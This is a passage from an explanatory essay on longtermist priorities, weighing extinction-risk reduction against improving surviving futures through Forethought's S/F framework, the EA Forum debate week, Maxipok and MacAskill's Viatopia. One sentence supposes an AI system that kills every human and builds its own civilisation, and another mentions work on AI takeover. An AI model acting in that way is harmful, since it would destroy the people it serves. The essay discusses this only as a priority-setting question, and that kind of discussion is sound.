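| 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

Whenever *F* is lower than *S*, there is more to gain from improving surviving futures than from making survival more likely. So MacAskill can say that, with *F* at 10%, his argument about scale holds as long as existential risk is below 90%. If *F* is 90%, there is more to gain from making survival more likely, unless the risk is already below 10%.

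Forethought considers values from 65% to 99% for *S* and from 1% to 50% for *F*, which give ratios in the last column from 1.9 to 9,801. It settles on roughly 100. MacAskill suggests that someone who is unsure about *F* should expect a higher ratio than their middle estimate implies, because the ratio is so large in the extreme cases. But averaging ratios can mislead. Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is equally likely to be 1% or 90%. The ratios are 396 and 0.4, which average about 198, but the expected gain from perfecting *F* (0.436) is less than five times the expected gain from eliminating risk (0.091).

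Another difficulty is that the split between *S* and *F* depends on what counts as survival. On a linear view, common-sense utopia is worth far less than 0.001, so a world that settled permanently into one by 2100 would count as having failed to survive. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 70% chance of a permanent common-sense utopia and a 10% chance of a best feasible future. If the utopia counts as survival, *S* is 80% and *F* is about 12.5%. If it doesn't, *S* is 10% and *F* is 100%, so all the room for improvement is in survival. The forecast and the value of anything people could do about it are the same in both cases.

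### Which worlds need saving?

*S* and *F* may also be correlated. Forethought imagines that our world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. If people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they save is worth only 1.9% in expectation, compared with an average of 10% across the two worlds.

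The opposite correlation is also possible. If AI programs can be made far more efficient than existing ones, AI may become dangerous sooner, but a civilisation that survives could create more value with the same computers. Forethought thinks the first effect is probably stronger, but calls this debatable.

The case for improving surviving futures is weaker if survival is very unlikely. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* considers a 99% chance of extinction. Eliminating that risk would multiply the expected value of the future by 100, so work on *F* would need to offer at least a hundredfold improvement to have as much potential. It would also be hard to know what would help, because people would survive only if something unusual happened, perhaps a war that stopped AI development or governments acting much more sensibly than expected. Giving governments more power over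 AI companies might improve the future if governments were acting sensibly, but make it worse if a war had stopped AI development.

All these comparisons assume that *F* is positive. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* points out that putting extinction risk first depends on human survival having a highly positive expected value. If *F* were −5%, raising *S* would lower the expected value, while raising *F* would still increase it.

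### A debate among people who set priorities

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction than to increase the value of futures in which "we" survive. "On the margin" referred to where the next undecided worker or funder would do the most good. Users rated their agreement on a scale, and could explain their vote in the *Discussion Thread* and change it during the week.

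Participants disagreed about whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the futures in which humanity survives. Many favoured preventing extinction because they doubted that anyone could improve those futures. One thought that making good futures better was probably more important but much less tractable. Another was uncomfortable about shaping the future beyond making sure it exists, since visions that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad now. Among those who favoured improving the future, some thought it would contain more suffering than happiness, and others thought it good to help future people but saw no value in ensuring that they exist.

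The votes are hard to interpret because the organisers defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth. An AI system that killed every human and then built its own civilisation would therefore not have caused "our" extinction. At least one voter ignored this definition, while another relied on it to count most work on AI risk as improving futures where "we" survive. So two people who wanted to fund the same projects could have voted in opposite directions. The voters also chose to take part, so even a clear majority would be evidence only of what people who already took the question seriously thought.

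*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) records a more detailed written discussion from 17 March. MacAskill proposed replacing the two options with four: ensuring that there is a future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human-controlled futures more likely. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions fade unless some event locks them in. MacAskill replied that he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut feeling was that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in.

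### A large gain may be hard to achieve

A large possible improvement is no use to someone who can't bring it about. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that flourishing and survival are roughly equal priorities.

A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic without anyone else's agreement. Rights for digital minds and rules for dividing up space would need laws and often treaties, which the people who stood to lose would oppose. Forethought adds that some of these problems arise late, so early work on them may be irrelevant. New fields also take years to develop, and superintelligent AI might arrive first.

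Forethought's main reason for optimism is that work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics once looked hopeless too. MacAskill was sceptical of that work, but there are now dozens of organisations to work for or donate to. This shows that a neglected field can grow quickly, though it doesn't show that the risks have fallen.

Survival also has far more potential support. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them. Hardly anyone would pay to put distant galaxies to their best use, so an extra person working on that problem might achieve more than one working on survival. But as Tremlett objected in the symposium, the $10 million figure is meant for much smaller decisions. And if people already want to survive, persuading them to act on that wish may be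 easier than interesting them in the galaxies.

Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel out. Multiplying these ranges by its range for scale gives a result between about 0.2, which favours survival, and about 98,000, which favours flourishing. Because this range is so wide, Forethought is right to conclude only that both deserve serious work. It adds that, for someone choosing a career, their own skills will often determine which to work on.

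People who expect others never to share their values might instead seek power for themselves. Forethought imagines someone with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold. If values never converge, that might raise the future's value, by that person's standards, from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if they held all the power. If values broadly converge, *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, then raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 is worth about as much. Forethought thinks a person could do better than that over a lifetime, but this is quite optimistic, since ten thousand people who each raised the chance by that much would together halve a 20% risk.

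### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

*Beyond Existential Risk* interprets Maxipok as a claim about all the most important decisions, so a single important exception, such as the world government example, refutes it. On that interpretation, an option that achieves, say, 90% of the greatest possible overall gain must also achieve about 88% of the greatest possible gain from avoiding catastrophe. But Bostrom proposed Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and people can have good reason to follow a rule that sometimes fails.

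Suppose someone faces a hundred equally important decisions. If they follow Maxipok, they choose the better option in 70 of them. If they try to estimate every effect on the future, they choose the better option in only 60, because their guesses about distant institutions are mostly noise. They should follow Maxipok, even though they will choose wrongly 30 times. A critic who wants them to abandon it would have to offer another rule that people can apply more successfully. Doubts about foresight therefore strengthen the case for Maxipok, even if they don't support Dichotomy, the claim that futures fall into two clusters.

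A weaker version of Dichotomy might also be enough to support Maxipok. Perhaps most permanent changes that predictably make the future worse make it drastically worse, as a lasting dictatorship would. Preventing existential catastrophes would then prevent most harmful lock-ins too, even if some futures had intermediate values. Maxipok is also easier for rivals to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent.

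*Beyond Existential Risk* would replace Maxipok with a broader principle of avoiding harmful lock-in and improving any lock-in that does occur. It recommends working on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Nobody can measure so small a change, but some of the paper's proposals are fairly concrete. For example, countries could require major treaties on digital minds or space to be renewed, or temporarily ban claims to resources in space.

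### Viatopia

MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) suggests a goal for people who don't know what the best future looks like. A *viatopia* is a society that hasn't yet reached a near-best future but is on course for one, even if nobody there can yet describe it. MacAskill compares it to a good education for a teenager who hasn't decided what to do in life. One form of viatopia could be the "long reflection", an earlier proposal by MacAskill and Ord in which a safe and stable world debates what makes life good.

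MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but past ideals often look horrifying to later generations, and ours might too. Protopians, a term from the writer Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough during a transition to superintelligent AI, when many enormous problems would arise together. People would have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser and safer first, and protopianism has no method for setting those priorities.

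His provisional description begins with *societal primary goods*, which help a society whatever its members want. They include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and benefit from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well. People should keep many futures possible, reflect on their values and let better arguments win, and their institutions should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Someone working towards viatopia would therefore try to raise both *S* and *F*.

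A society counts as a viatopia only if it is already on track for a near-best future, so the definition gives little guidance on how a society could become one. Abundance and technology would also help people with terrible aims, so most of the benefit has to come from good reflection and good decisions. Relying on these assumes that better arguments tend to win.

Requiring stability could also conflict with keeping options open. If a constitution could be amended only with 95% of the vote, a would-be dictator would find it very hard to abolish free debate. But if the founders had wrongly denied digital minds a vote, a minority of just over 5% could keep that rule for as long as the constitution lasted.
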